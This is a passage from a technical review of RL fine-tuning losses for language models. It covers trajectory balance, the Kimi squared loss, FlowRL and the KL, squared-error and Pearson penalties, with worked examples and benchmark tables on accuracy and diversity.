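| Llama 3.2 1B, asynchronous, 8 processors | 5.7 hours | 0.35 | 98.1% |

All five rows use trajectory balance. Adding searchers increased variety, but with GPT-2 even 64 processors did not produce as much variety as the slower method. With Llama, variety rose slightly and the success rate fell.

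The maths experiment did not measure diversity, because the team scored only the single answer that the model builds from its most likely tokens. Training was also nearly on-policy, since for 95% of questions the trainer used answers from models at most three updates old. Accuracy fell when it used more old data. In summarization, training still worked with an even mix of new and old answers, but the win rate fell from 0.82 to 0.67 when the share of new answers dropped from 50% to 40%.

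### The squared loss in Kimi K1.5 and K2

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained its 2025 language models Kimi K1.5 and K2 with a close relative of this loss. Fawkes and Hartford write it, in effect, as the square of

β log(q(x)/q_old(x)) − (r(x) − average reward).

This is the trajectory balance error multiplied by β, with two changes. The reference is q_old, the model that generated the current batch, instead of a fixed starting model, and the average reward for the question replaces β log Z.

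The literature gives two justifications for the second change, which concern approximations of different quantities. Fawkes and Hartford say it is accurate when β is small or the model has barely changed since it generated the batch. They are approximating the batch estimate that Bartoldson and colleagues use, which contains the term log(q_old/q). This term vanishes if q equals q_old and matters little after multiplication by a small β, leaving the average reward. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, are approximating the true log Z, and say the change is accurate when β is large. For example, if 10% of answers are correct, and correct answers earn a reward of 1 and the others 0, the average reward is 0.1, while β log Z is 0.77 at β = 0.1 and 0.105 at β = 10.

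Using the average reward instead of the correct Z is harmless for the first update on a fresh batch, since a constant does not change the average on-policy gradient. It matters if training continues on the same batch until the loss stops falling. In the example, the correct Z would then raise the share of correct answers from 10% to 99.96%. With the average reward, the loss has a target that cannot be reached, because correct answers would have to become e^9, or about 8,100, times as likely, and a 10% share can grow at most tenfold. Minimizing the loss raises their share to only 75%. If only 1% of answers start out correct, the average reward raises that share to 26%, while the correct Z would raise it to more than 99%.

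Xu and colleagues prove that this compromise is the exact solution to a different problem, which is to maximize reward minus two penalties. One is the usual KL penalty, and the other, based on the χ² divergence, discourages large changes in probability. The second penalty has the strongest effect when success is rare, which is also when a few lucky samples could skew the training. In their maths experiments, the Kimi loss did better than GRPO and was more stable.

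Moving the reference has a larger effect on the target, which shifts from a posterior toward a reward maximizer. Each round of exact KL updates multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β), so after n rounds the target is the original model times exp(nr/β). If β is 0.1 and two answers differ in reward by 0.1, the odds between them grow by a factor of e each round, or about 22,000 after ten rounds. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that such updates converge to the original model restricted to the highest-scoring answers.

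That maximizer can still spread its probability over many answers. Every exact round of training, including under the Kimi loss, preserves the relative probabilities of answers with equal rewards, so a model that began with several ways to solve a problem should keep them. But real training uses small batches, and a method that happens to be missing from a batch isn't reinforced.

### FlowRL's accuracy and diversity

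In *FlowRL*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) present trajectory balance as an alternative to reward maximization for models that write long solutions. They train a small network to predict log Z from the question. They also divide the log-probabilities under both the model and the reference by the length of the solution, because log-probabilities summed over thousands of tokens become large enough to make training unstable. Finally, they weight each solution by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the model that generated it, and clip this ratio to stay near 1.

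Dividing by length changes the target. The loss is now zero when log(q/ref) equals the answer's length times a quantity that depends on its reward. Suppose a quarter of the reference model's answers are correct and most correct answers have 1,000 tokens. A perfectly trained model makes a correct 1,000-token answer four times as likely as before, but a correct 1,500-token answer eight times as likely. A target proportional to ref(x) exp(βr(x)) would raise the probability of both by the same factor if they had the same reward.

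The next table gives accuracy. The maths columns show averages over six benchmarks for 7- and 32-billion-parameter models, and the code columns show LiveCodeBench results for a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Maths, 7B | Maths, 32B | Code, average of 16 attempts | Code, solved in at least one of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE++ | 31.5% | 27.1% | 30.5% | 52.7% |
| GRPO | 32.5% | 38.3% | 32.8% | 52.3% |
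| PPO | 32.0% | 43.3% | 35.1% | 54.5% |
| FlowRL | 35.6% | 48.4% | 37.4% | 56.3% |

FlowRL has the best averages, but not the best result on every benchmark. On AMC 2023, a school competition, the 7B model solved 54.5% of the problems with FlowRL and 66.7% with REINFORCE++. On AIME 2024, a harder competition, the 32B model did better with PPO than with FlowRL.

Zhu and colleagues measured diversity by having GPT-4o-mini rate how much the solutions to AIME problems differed. FlowRL scored nearly twice as high as PPO, the most diverse of the other methods. But these ratings are weaker evidence of diversity than a count of distinct valid answers. Sinha and colleagues' HypoSpace test provides such a count, and FlowRL did about as badly on it as GRPO.

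The code results also suggest that the variety had limited practical value. If FlowRL's solutions covered more approaches, its lead over PPO should grow when only one of 16 attempts has to succeed. Instead, it fell from 2.3 percentage points on the average attempt to 1.8.

Zhu and colleagues credit the gains to matching the distribution instead of maximizing reward. But they minimize reverse KL, because they can sample only from the model, and their target resembles that of ordinary KL-regularized training. The implementation also matters a great deal. Without the clipped weights, the 7B model's average maths score fell from 35.6% to 26.7%, a surprisingly large effect for weights that stay near 1.

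### Different penalties with a 50-step delay

Fawkes and Hartford tested their family of penalties on language models, using answers sampled from a copy of the model 50 updates behind the one being trained. They trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, on GSM8K and the harder MATH dataset. Each configuration ran for 300 steps with three random seeds, and used no clipping or importance weights. Standard GRPO did not work with this delay, so they compared their penalties with a version of PPO adapted for outdated data.

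All the new losses trained stably, while PPO's results varied widely between models. As expected, the forward KL penalty kept the models' answers more varied (higher entropy), the Pearson penalty favoured reward over entropy, and squared error lay between them. The differences in entropy also appeared on competition maths and medical questions outside the training data, although every model scored very poorly on them.

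It is doubtful that the forward KL penalty worked here by protecting rare answers. The team set β to 0.001 and multiplied each balance error by β before applying the penalty. On that scale the log-ratio between the new and old models almost disappears, and mainly the reward is left. The paper's formulas then give every correct answer to a question the same upward push, however rare it is:

| Share of answers that are correct | Forward KL | Squared error | Pearson |
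|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.32 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 50% | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 90% | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The penalties differ in how much weight they give each question. Under forward KL, a correct answer to a hard question gets about 20 times the weight of a correct answer to an easy one. The ratio is 9 under squared error and 4 under Pearson. Training with forward KL therefore focuses less on perfecting what the model can already do, which may be why the model's entropy stays higher. However, the forward KL penalty did nothing to restore a neglected line of reasoning.

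### One answer or a range of answers

A maths student who needs one correct solution is better served by a model that always uses one reliable method than by a model that also tries others. Spreading probability does more harm in long texts. A model that makes a fatal mistake with probability 0.001 at each token completes only 37% of 1,000-token solutions without one. Mode-seeking training aims to remove such mistakes, even if some good solutions are lost too.

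The argument is weaker if the user can check answers and try again. Suppose one method solves 60% of problems and another solves a different 30%. A model that always uses the first method solves 60% of the problems, however many attempts it gets. A model that picks between the methods at random solves only 45% on a single attempt, but almost 90% within 16 attempts. Variety also helps during training, because a model cannot learn from a method it no longer tries.

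Narrowing the samples is a problem when they are meant to represent uncertainty. Suppose the evidence gives a 60% chance that a plan is safe and a 40% chance that it is harmful. A model that always concludes "safe" is right 60% of the time, while one that samples its conclusions in proportion to these probabilities is right 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A reward for correct answers therefore favours the first model, even though its samples imply that there is no risk.

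A mass-covering loss would not fix this on its own. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the ideal sampler varies its reasoning but always reaches the same answer. Zhu and colleagues measured this kind of variety, which does not indicate how likely the answer is to be true. To indicate that, the reward has to be a prior times the likelihood of something observed, as in the story task, where the sampler infers the middle of a story from its known beginning and end.

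The score then has to be good. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method improves a model's inference but not its knowledge, and their arithmetic model gave its highest scores to reasoning chains that explained nothing. A user would also have to add together samples that word the same explanation differently before treating the proportions as probabilities. Hu and colleagues tested the proportions against a known target only for the random integers, where neither problem arises.
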